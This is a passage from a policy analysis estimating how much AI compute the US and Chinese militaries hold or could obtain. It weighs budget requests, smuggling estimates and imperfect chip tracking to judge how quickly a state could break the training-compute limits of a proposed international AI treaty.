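The stock could grow very quickly if Congress funds the administration's request. The Department of War has requested $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The department wants to own its main computing sites instead of buying scattered clusters. The plan also includes contractor-run facilities, regional centers in the United States and abroad, and containers of chips that troops could take into the field. The regional centers would support what the department calls a "strategic training core". This matters for a treaty because it indicates that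 the Pentagon intends to train models on this hardware, as well as run models it buys.

Two smaller figures often appear beside the $46 billion. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported a $29.5 billion plan called the AI Arsenal initiative. It would pay for hardened data centers at several sites, all approved for the most sensitive intelligence, and a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers to fill them. Defence Blog reported $4.2 billion in the procurement line for sovereign AI infrastructure.

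These three sums total almost $80 billion, but they probably overlap. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the $46 billion itself as a multi-year investment in "a sovereign AI arsenal", and the Department of War's summary does not divide the money among the program's parts. It is safer to treat $46 billion as the limit for the whole Pentagon program and $29.5 billion as the part most clearly meant for government-owned chips and buildings.

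The intelligence agencies' $9 billion is a separate request, as far as public reporting shows. Part of it would pay for facilities that can house Grace Blackwell chips.

Other AI items in the budget would buy few chips. Greenberg Traurig lists $6.8 billion for fitting AI into military systems and $2.2 billion for research. The Department of War also asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" but gave no unclassified details, so some of that money could buy hardware.

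Private money could matter as much as any of these requests. Amazon announced a $50 billion effort in 2025 to upgrade its cloud services for the government, according to the Inquirer. Congress does not have to approve construction that Amazon finances itself, although the company presumably expects agencies to pay for using it. Some of that capacity will serve unclassified work, which a treaty could open to inspectors, but the split between classified and unclassified work is not public.

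### Turning dollars into chips

To convert these sums into H100e, an analyst needs a price per H100e that covers the building as well as the chip. Hardware prices are fairly well documented. In early 2025, Colossus cost about $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 each. If computing per dollar keeps improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the price would fall to about $20,000 per H100e by early 2027. Pilz and colleagues project that a 2030 machine will cost $200 billion and have the computing power of about 20 million H100e, or $10,000 per H100e.

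Buildings, power supply and cooling are extra. Large commercial contracts give a rough price for everything. The State of AI Report lists a $300 billion deal between OpenAI and Oracle for about 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, and a $9.7 billion deal between Microsoft and the data-center company IREN for 200 megawatts. If each H100e needs 0.9 kilowatts, as estimated from the Navy's rack, OpenAI is paying about $60,000 per H100e and Microsoft about $44,000. These prices also cover several years of electricity, staff and the owner's profit, so construction alone should cost less. Secret facilities also need guards, shielding and workers with security clearances, which add to the cost.

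The worked examples therefore use three prices per H100e: $25,000, $40,000 and $60,000. The low price is the projected 2027 hardware price plus 25% for buildings, and the high price matches the Oracle deal. The examples all assume that the whole sum goes to computing sites, which overstates the result for the broader requests.

| Sum | At $60,000 per H100e | At $40,000 | At $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
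| $800 million moved to intelligence agencies' computing | 13,000 | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| $4.2 billion procurement line | 70,000 | 110,000 | 170,000 |
| $9 billion intelligence request | 150,000 | 230,000 | 360,000 |
| $29.5 billion AI Arsenal | 490,000 | 740,000 | 1,200,000 |
| $46 billion Pentagon program in full | 770,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,800,000 |
| $50 billion Amazon government cloud | 830,000 | 1,300,000 | 2,000,000 |

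The rows overlap, so adding them would double-count some compute. The timing is also uncertain. If the Pentagon spread $46 billion over several years, it would end up with more compute because later purchases would cost less per H100e, but it would not have the full fleet until around 2030.

A program of this size would be hard to hide. At the middle price, the AI Arsenal would need around 670 megawatts, more than twice what Colossus used in early 2025. Pilz and colleagues compared Colossus's power use to that of 250,000 households. Foreign analysts would probably notice new substations and cooling plants long before the chips were running, though they might still misjudge the number of chips by a factor of two.

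### What Congress had approved by December 2026

American defense spending normally goes through annual appropriations bills, but the administration put the whole $46 billion for AI infrastructure in a separate $350 billion package that it hoped Congress would pass by reconciliation. This procedure lets a Senate majority pass certain budget measures without the 60 votes that most bills need. Republicans could therefore pass the package without Democratic support, but only if they stayed almost completely united.

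In June, Senator Mitch McConnell, who chaired the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, called another reconciliation bill with defense money "really not an option", MeriTalk reported. Analysts interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* noted that Republicans could lose only one or two votes in the House. One of them, Byron Callan, said that advanced programs such as drones employ fewer voters than factories that build missiles and aircraft. Data centers also have few defenders in Congress, since they need few staff once built. On November 19, Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen".

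The regular bills offer little help. The House spending bill follows the administration's regular request and leaves the $350 billion to be sought separately, according to Insinna (2026), in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*. The House's defense policy bill also leaves it out, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft bill would move nearly $69 billion of the administration's reconciliation request into regular funding, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. On a rough count from the committee's figures, around $61 billion of that is for munitions, the Golden Dome missile defense program, F-35 fighters and drones. Even if all the rest went to AI chips and buildings, it would cover about a sixth of the $46 billion. The bill also funds the intelligence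 agencies, whose details are secret, so it could include some of their $9 billion without any public sign.

No version had become law by the end of November. Congress had passed a stopgap that kept agencies running at existing funding levels until December 11, and senators expected another to last until February or March, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The sovereign AI procurement line received nothing in 2026, so a stopgap would give it nothing unless Congress wrote in an exception. The White House had asked for some exceptions, including extra defense money and funds for Golden Dome, but Trapnell does not mention AI computing among them.

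The emergency request that the White House sent Congress in June, mainly to pay for the war with Iran, might also have included money for military compute. It sought $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was for defense. According to *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), the closest item to AI funding was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what it would buy. Lackey works for a company that sells AI planning software to the military and was arguing for more software funding, but the fact that the request did not mention new computing sites is also relevant to chips.

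The only new money for chips that officials had clearly begun to move was therefore the intelligence agencies' $800 million, or about 20,000 H100e at the middle price. Chips from the larger requests would arrive slowly even if Congress changed its mind. Congress passed about $150 billion in defense money by reconciliation in 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts and other obligations. The Inquirer's sources also expected a significant delay before Amazon and others could house Grace Blackwell chips for secret work, because companies cannot quickly convert ordinary data centers to classified use.

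For a treaty signed in 2027, the installed stock is thus a better starting point than the requests. But the requests show how much compute the US defense department would want an exclusion to allow. A cap comfortably above present holdings could be far below what the Pentagon says it needs. Negotiators would also have to decide whether data centers under construction count from the day of signing or from the day the chips are switched on.

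### China and other states

China publishes only the total and a broad breakdown of its defense budget, without the kind of line items that let Defence Blog find a $4.2 billion program. No one has published a credible count of the AI chips held by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) or a list of its AI computing centers.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and could identify 97 AI chips in them, nearly all American-designed. The count is mainly evidence of how little the records capture, because a military that wanted thousands of chips would have had no reason to advertise the purchase. The research also predates the American export controls of 2022 and the rise of large language models.

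Figures for a whole country's compute are better than figures for its military and intelligence agencies alone. Pilz and colleagues found that China had about 15% of the capacity on their worldwide list and the United States about 75%. They thought Chinese owners might have become more secretive, but doubted that this had affected the list's coverage. The 15% includes systems owned by companies, universities and local governments, as well as any military systems the researchers happened to find.

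If each country's armed forces held the same portion of national compute, these shares would put the PLA's stock at a fifth of the US military's, or 10,000 to 30,000 H100e. This is a very crude guess, and there is no evidence for the assumption behind it. The PLA might hold a larger portion because the government gives military AI priority, or it might own few chips and rely on state-linked commercial centers when it needs more. If it relies on those centers, other governments could count its own chips accurately and still know little about how much compute it could use.

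Chinese officials can read American budget requests and estimate the planned stock of compute to within a factor of two or three, while American officials must rely on spies for a comparable figure. A treaty that required each side to declare one total would therefore require China to reveal more, because the United States has already published much of the answer. American negotiators would also find it harder to tell whether a Chinese declaration was honest, so they would probably insist on a way to check it.

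Estimates for other states are mostly upper limits based on civilian supercomputers. According to the State of AI Report's list, three research supercomputers, Germany's JUPITER, Switzerland's Alps and Britain's Isambard-AI, have 23,536, 10,752 and 5,448 GH200 chips respectively. Few European armed forces are likely to own more AI chips than their country's leading public supercomputer has, but this is inferred from cost and nobody has checked it. The list omits Asgard, a classified AI supercomputer that France's defense ministry opened in 2025. It also has no entry for Russia, more likely because information is missing than because Russia has no chips.

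## Judging whether that compute alone would be enough

The chips that American armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories already hold could, in theory, exceed the limit in the strictest draft treaty in less than a day. If a treaty instead froze training runs at the size of today's largest, exceeding that limit would take the same chips between about four months and two years, even if officials could link all of them and stop their other work. The table calculates these times by dividing the size of each run by the computing power each stock of chips delivers at 35% utilization.

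| Stock of chips (H100e) | 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty's ban) | 10^26 (example of a licensing ceiling) | 5 × 10^26 (estimate for Grok 4) | 1.3 × 10^27 (informal estimate for 2026 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 72-chip rack (180) | 6 months | 50 years | 250 years | 650 years |
| PLA, low guess (10,000) | 3 days | 11 months | 4.5 years | 12 years |
| El Capitan alone (43,000) | under a day | 11 weeks | 13 months | 2.7 years |
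| US installed, low (55,000) | under a day | 2 months | 10 months | 2.1 years |
| US installed, high (145,000) | under a day | 3 weeks | 4 months | 10 months |
| AI Arsenal, if funded (740,000) | under a day | 5 days | 3 weeks | 2 months |

### One rack against a low ceiling

The smallest stock in the table is the Naval Postgraduate School's single rack, and two sources support its rating. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one GB200, the chip in Nvidia's earlier Blackwell racks, as 2.53 H100e, or 182 for a rack of 72. The Navy's rack has the newer GB300, and the school's figure for the whole machine also works out to 2.53 H100e per chip.

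At 35% utilization, the rack would pass 10^24 FLOP after 184 days. It would pass Scher and colleagues' 10^23 limit on post-training in 18 days, and the 10^22 threshold, above which developers need permission, in less than two days. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, which Scher and colleagues call optimistic, it would reach 10^24 in 64 days. All the chips sit in one cabinet with fast links between them, so the engineers wouldn't need to train across distant sites.

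A larger force could complete a 10^24 run with little loss of capacity. One percent of the low American estimate, 550 H100e, could finish it in 60 days. The points below about scattered chips and busy machines therefore mostly don't affect whether a military could break the low ceiling.

A breach on that scale would gain a military very little. Anyone can already download models trained with more compute than the ban allows, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would probably be no better than a free one unless training methods had improved a lot. The danger is a training run far above the limit. In 90 days, the installed American stock could deliver between 1.5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 150 to 400 times the limit. The 10,000 to 30,000 H100e guessed for the PLA could deliver roughly 30 to 80 times the limit. Every inspected data center would have to stay below the limit, so a military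 exclusion would be most valuable to its owner under the strictest treaty.

### A freeze or a high ceiling

Whether the American stock could break a freeze depends on whether its clusters can work together on one training run. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, is the largest known machine in the inventory. On its own it would need 13 months for a run the size of Grok 4's and 2.7 years for one the size of the largest 2026 models. The whole stock working together, at the high estimate of 145,000 H100e, would need four months and ten months. But up to 100,000 of those H100e are in Pentagon clusters and classified clouds whose individual sizes are not public. If the clusters stay separate, the existing stock is too slow to threaten a freeze much, although a government willing to wait could still finish a run.

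El Capitan alone could pass a licensing ceiling of 10^26 FLOP in 77 days. If negotiators raised the ceiling to 10^27, the whole American stock would need 7 to 20 months to pass it, and the PLA's would need three to nine years, depending on how large it is.

These results would change if Congress funded the AI Arsenal, the administration's building program. At the middle price, the government would own about 740,000 H100e, enough for a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in two months. Even at the highest price, the program would buy 490,000, enough to finish the same run in 88 days. The freeze would also hold the forbidden size at its level on the day of signing, so a run on chips that arrived in 2029 would still be subject to the limit set in 2027.

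A determined government could spend far more than the $29.5 billion. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* finds that a national project could build far larger clusters while spending a smaller share of GDP per year than the United States spent on NASA during the Apollo program. Consolidating existing compute under one organization would alone bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. The researchers warn that they may be too optimistic, because a government might start such a project during a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

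### Experiments before the final run

These times cover only the final training run. Developers also run many smaller experiments to choose a model's design, data and training settings, and together these use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and that other laboratories show the same pattern. In 2025, OpenAI split its total compute about evenly between research and inference (running finished models for customers).

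Epoch AI also estimated how much compute each of the five largest American developers was using at the end of 2025. The last column compares the installed American military stock, 55,000 to 145,000 H100e, with the median estimate for each company.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range | US military stock as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 3–8% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3–9% |
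| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5–12% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6–15% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 9–24% |

The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest for a company of that size, because OpenAI published the electrical capacity it used (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025) and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The shares in the last column also overstate the military's relative computing power, because the military estimate is for late 2026 and the companies have kept growing since the dates of their own estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would roughly quadruple their computing power during 2026, which would put OpenAI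 near 7 million H100e.

A rough calculation puts OpenAI's research compute in 2025 at about ten times the estimate for Grok 4's training. If OpenAI's fleet grew smoothly that year from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e, it averaged about 900,000. Half of that, used for research at 35% utilization for a year, comes to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer releases more than one model a year, so the total compute for a single model is probably less than ten times that of its final run. Two times is a reasonable minimum, because experiments take more than half of the total.

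A violator that had to do all this research itself would be much slower. If a Grok 4-sized run took twice the compute, the American stock would need between 7 and 20 months to finish it. If it took ten times the compute, the American stock would need between three and eight years. The AI Arsenal would still finish in about six weeks in the first case and just over seven months in the second.

But a violator could often skip most of the experiments, because it would already have a working recipe. At 10^24 FLOP, recipes are public, so the multiplier for experiments is close to one. For a run the size of today's leading models, a few companies hold the recipes, and a government might get them from a company under its jurisdiction. Only a run well beyond anything yet attempted would need a lot of new research. The multiplier therefore offers the least protection under the low ceiling, where the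 parties would need it most.

AI companies have also done frontier research with much smaller fleets than today's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4, and that Anthropic had about 209,000 at the end of 2024. The high estimate of American military compute falls between these figures. With the necessary researchers, a military with that many chips could have competed with a leading laboratory two or three years ago.

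### What would slow a military run

The most obvious physical obstacle is that the chips are scattered across bases. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. In Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo method, each group of chips works alone for many steps, then sends the others a compressed update while its own training continues. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that models trained this way scored about as well as models trained normally, with roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. The largest had 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while leading models have hundreds of billions. The tests make training across several bases plausible, but they don't show that it works at the size a freeze would forbid.

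Security rules add to the difficulty. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the secure buildings where Americans handle highly classified material. The computers there have no connection to outside networks, guards control entry, and few people have access to more than one working area. An engineer trying to find out why a large run keeps failing would have trouble getting help from a colleague at another site. Officials would also need to approve special links before two sites could share a run. But the same rules would help a violator keep the run secret.

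Military chips are also already in use. An 11-week training run on El Capitan would interrupt its weapons simulations, and Livermore's scientists would notice. The intelligence agencies had too few of the newest chips in 2026 to run the latest commercial models, so using any of them for a training run would disrupt current work. If the Pentagon and the other owners could spare a fifth of the compute in the high American estimate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 19 months, compared with four months using all of it.

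Experienced researchers are probably scarcer than chips. Those who have managed very large training runs work mostly at a handful of companies, and American agencies have relied on those companies' models. A military could hire some of them or borrow them from contractors, but each would need a security clearance, and a sudden move of well-known people into secret work might alert foreign intelligence. Text for pre-training is less of a problem. Ten trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, which a courier could carry into a closed building on a few hard drives. The specialized exercises that companies use in post-training are harder to assemble because experts have to write or check many of them.

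These obstacles matter for a frontier freeze because the existing stock of compute is already borderline. A government could overcome most of them with time and money. The AI Arsenal would address the scattering of chips by concentrating large numbers of them at a few sites.

### Plan A's hidden project

Completing a forbidden training run is easier than reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human expert) while everyone else holds back. The most detailed public estimate of how long a secret project would need to reach superintelligence comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development ends in disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on the group's new proposal, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040.

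In Plan A, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. They then let AI improve slowly, mainly by adding compute, and require companies to publish how they train their models. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, argued that the plan is feasible because about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centers that governments could declare. He thought a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

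In one branch of the scenario, China cheats with about 500,000 H100e. A member of the team told a reader that the world would have about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research. The hidden project would therefore have 0.25% of the world's compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives the team's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The 500,000 figure is consistent with that estimate if it represents the untraced 1.5% of China's own chips, which would give China about 33 million, or a sixth of the world's total.

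Alexander reports that the team calculates such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, mainly because progress depends on compute for experiments as well as final training runs. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member wrote that the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal AI systems as researchers, because inspectors would monitor what those systems do.

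The same comment put the chance that a hidden project reaches AI as good as the top human experts, undetected and before 2040, at about 10%. The team thinks the deal itself has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then. Both figures come from the team's model and judgment, and no comparable project exists to check them against.

### What critics dispute

One reader of the scenario was "baffled" by the cheating branch. The pause takes full effect in early 2030, and in a branch where companies race ahead, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The hidden project therefore seems to start only a year away from superintelligence, yet by the reader's estimate it would not get there until around 2044. The reader added that the project could read nearly every new idea, because companies must publish their research.

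The team member replied that the leading laboratories would be doing their year of work with vastly more compute. A simple formula, much cruder than the team's model, makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the leading laboratories are one year from the goal, the hidden project has a thirtieth of their compute, and research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power *a*. The project then needs 30^*a* years. If research speed is fully proportional to compute (*a* = 1), that is 30 years. At *a* = 0.7 it is 11 years, close to the team's answer, and at *a* = 0.3 it is less than three.

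Published ideas shorten these times. If a breakthrough let everyone reach the same result with a tenth of the compute, the project's effective disadvantage would fall from 30-fold to threefold, and at *a* = 0.7 it would need about two years instead of 11. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage from the scenario in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job, described there as "a huge gift" to any covert project. In the story, the American and Chinese presidents argue and then both ban the method. The critique objects that Plan A gives governments no procedure for settling such disputes, so nobody can be sure they would agree on a ban in time.

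The dispute is therefore about how much of the remaining progress needs large amounts of compute and how much could come from ideas that a small project can copy. The AI Futures Project believes that compute matters more. A member of the project argued that sudden design improvements that need far less compute than the leading models have been rare, and that researchers have long tried and failed to build more brain-like AI. One commenter estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale, but gave no source. Another expected researchers to find and publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research.

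The AI Futures Project has the stronger case on ordinary, gradual improvements, because many of them help only in very large models. Its case is weaker on a rare breakthrough, because a lack of past examples is weak evidence about a decade in which millions of AI systems would be doing research. The plan also depends on regulators slowing the search for better methods. A podcast host who interviewed a team member said the member conceded that the slowdown has to come from regulation because publishing everything would not be enough. A commenter who imagined the bureaucracy in detail doubted that governments could slow such progress by more than a factor of two.

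The same commenter worried less about hidden projects than Plan A does, and proposed a stricter deal that would destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips. If governments went that far, the commenter thought spies would have a more than 70% chance of discovering a hidden project, which would then very likely be bombed. Most AI chips also fail after about five years, as the commenter understood it, which would badly hurt a ten-year project that couldn't replace them. The commenter thought Plan A was more exposed, because whoever secretly built a smarter AI could put it to work on the large computing clusters and robots that already existed.

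### From a hidden project to a military exclusion

The scenario's 500,000 H100e is close to what the AI Arsenal would buy at the highest price, but the Pentagon would own its chips openly and so avoid several obstacles that slow a hidden project. It wouldn't need to conceal the buildings, power supply or staff, and it could replace failed chips unless the treaty forbade it. Inspectors also wouldn't see how the military used commercial AI models on excluded chips, so it could use those models for AI research without the monitoring that Plan A relies on. The team's 10% figure is therefore probably too low for an exclusion of the same size.

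The relative size of the stock also matters. The installed American stock is smaller than 230,000 H100e, which is about a thirtieth of OpenAI's projected compute at the end of 2026, so today it would be at an even greater disadvantage than the scenario's hidden project. A completed AI Arsenal would have about a ninth of OpenAI's projected compute, but it would take several years to build, and OpenAI would probably have grown by then.

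Under a strict treaty, a small stock of chips could become a large relative advantage. A member of the Plan A team objected to the proposal to destroy chip production for this reason. A secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little under Plan A, where everyone else keeps building, but might gain a lot under a full shutdown. He imagined that by 2040 such a project could have improved its methods ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research, while the rest of the world had made no progress. At the top of the estimated range, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies may already hold roughly 100,000 chips outside the weapons laboratories.

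## Adding commercial clusters that a government could divert

A government that decided to break a treaty would have no reason to use only its excluded chips. Companies own most of the world's AI chips, and a government could seize some of them openly or divert some in secret. The breakout times for excluded compute alone are therefore upper limits for any state with its own AI industry.

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The American military, intelligence and weapons-laboratory stock, at 55,000 to 145,000 H100e, is less than 1% of that. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million by the end of 2026.

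Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 5 million H100e. Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a later estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

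On the 2025 figures, Washington could reach roughly 14 million H100e by taking over its own industry, and Beijing perhaps 2 million, counting smuggled chips. A Chinese negotiator probably has more reason to worry about Google's data centers than about any cluster the Pentagon owns.

### Open seizure

The best public estimate of how much compute a government could gather comes from Epoch AI's 2025 study of a national AI project, in which the US government would pool private companies' chips and spend heavily on new ones. Epoch first estimated that spending $244 billion a year for three years, with four-fifths going to hardware, would buy enough compute for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. It then extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave about 27 million H100-equivalents and a run of roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch settled on 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027,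 about 500 times the largest run known at the time of the study.

The formula used in the worked examples gives 8 × 10^28 FLOP for 27 million H100e over 100 days. Nearly all of the gap between that and 2 × 10^29 comes from Epoch AI's choice of 40% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic. On either figure, a seized fleet could do far more training than any treaty limit is likely to allow. A tenth of the fleet could finish a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the informal estimate for the largest 2026 models, in 16 days.

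The estimate of 27 million is probably already too low. If the world's stock reaches 60 million H100e by the end of 2026 and the American share stays near 72%, the United States will have about 43 million.

Power would not stop a seizure, because seized chips already have power where they stand. It would be a problem only if a government wanted them all in one place. Epoch AI calculated that the whole project would need 7.4 gigawatts at a single site, compared with an average of 5.7 for New York City. That assumes chips draw well below their maximum on average; at the 0.9 kilowatts per H100e estimated from the Navy's rack, the figure is about 24 gigawatts. Time is a more serious constraint. Developers have to run tests before they scale up a training run, and Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and more effort than OpenAI expected.

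Other governments would notice a seizure almost at once, because inspectors would lose access to data centers they had been visiting and customers would lose service. Whether they could respond in time depends on the treaty's compute limit. A single site with 100,000 H100e would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours, so a government that took a day to react would be too late to prevent a breach, though it might prevent a much larger one.

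A treaty could guard against diversion by letting other parties shut down the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would eventually require software that lets either the United States or China halt work in any registered data center, with cruder switches until that software is ready. A defense ministry would be very unlikely to let a rival switch off its excluded chips. If the switches worked, a government that openly broke the treaty would have to rely mainly on its excluded compute. The exclusion would then matter more, even though it covers a tiny amount of compute compared with the commercial fleet.

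### What smuggling shows about undeclared chips

Covert diversion can involve undeclared chips, or declared chips used for forbidden work. The closest evidence on undeclared chips comes from smuggling into China, where the United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's compute. It is also at least four times the American military stock and more than 20 times the high guess for the PLA's.

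The researchers estimated the number from both the export and import sides of the trade. On the export side, they listed specific diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations. The alleged diversions add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up about nine-tenths of the compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The researchers' model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

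They then adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected cases. No one knows what share of smuggling is detected, so they drew on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect about 25% and 33% of cases, respectively. Their median guess for chip smuggling was 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. The result was about 530,000 H100e.

The Chinese-side estimate, about 700,000 H100e, is the number of gray-market sellers multiplied by the number of chips each one handled. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, with volumes ranging from a few hundred chips a year to many thousands. The published figure combines this estimate with the export-side one, which gets more weight because court documents give firmer quantities. Both estimates have a long upper tail, so averaging them pushed the combined median toward the higher one.

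Earlier work found amounts of the same order of magnitude. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone. Epoch AI modeled its resale calculation on the CNAS one and drew on much of the same reporting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

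Investigators reconstructed these flows after the chips had moved, and that delay may be the most useful finding for a treaty. Epoch AI observes that detection is easier than interception, since catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. It also notes that in the Supermicro case, a long time passed between an official hold on shipments to the front company and the indictment that made the allegations public. An export-control agency can still punish a smuggler a year later, but a treaty body that learned after a year that 100,000 chips were missing might find that the forbidden model already existed.

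Physical inspections did not always prevent diversion. Nvidia inspected one order of 2,400 chips on site because of its size, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted.

A treaty with serious political support might do better than export controls have, because it could fund more inspectors and get help from China's own government. The agency that enforces American export controls had a budget of $191 million when CNAS wrote, and smugglers probably made more than twice its annual enforcement budget from just three reported cases. But smuggling may also have been easier to detect than a state program would be. Selling the chips was legal inside China, so dealers advertised them, which a military buyer would not need to do. CNAS found 132 online listings with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s.

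Smuggled chips are also poorly suited to a large forbidden training run, because many were sold in small lots to many buyers. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time. A government that wanted to use them would first have to gather them, which would be a large and noticeable operation. The more immediate problem is that owners who bought chips in breach of American rules may not want to declare them. Without an amnesty, the treaty's starting inventory would be missing several hundred thousand H100e.

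Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. American rules generally allowed such rentals at the time. A treaty that counted only the chips on each party's territory would miss these chips too.

Ordinary phones and computers are a much smaller concern. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by Plan A's team that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all those in the world, and no government could enlist that many in secret. The largest successful training run spread over distant machines has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. However, 0.1% of a 10^27 FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, so a run of that size would matter under a ceiling that low.

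### The arithmetic of imperfect tracking

If a treaty body tracked 98.5% of the world's AI chips, the figure in Plan A, and the world had 20 million H100e, then 300,000 H100e would be untracked. At 35% utilization, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 55 days. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy and for a world stock of 60 million H100e.

| Share tracked | Missing from 20 million H100e | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Missing from 60 million H100e | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
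|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000,000 | 17 days | 3,000,000 | 6 days |
| 98.5% | 300,000 | 55 days | 900,000 | 18 days |
| 99.5% | 100,000 | 5 months | 300,000 | 55 days |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 2.3 years | 60,000 | 9 months |

If inspectors track the same share of compute, the untracked amount grows with the total stock. To keep that amount at 300,000 H100e, they would need to track 98.5% of a stock of 20 million H100e, but 99.5% of a stock of 60 million.

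Outsiders can already trace most chips, though well short of 98.5%. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, finds that public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced (78%) to the company that owns them. According to the survey, investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That corresponds roughly to the 95% row, although the survey counts chips regardless of speed and the table counts H100e.

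Public figures on chip ownership are also less exact than they appear. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own custom chips total between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100e. That range is 1.4 million H100e wide, nearly ten times the high estimate of American military compute. Inspectors with access to Google's records could narrow it greatly, but they would then depend on the honesty of Google and its suppliers.

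Some chips are also hard to locate because they are still on their way to a data center. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and only 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers for someone else. Several million H100e may therefore be in factories, trucks and warehouses at any time, where inspectors who visited only finished data centers would not find them.

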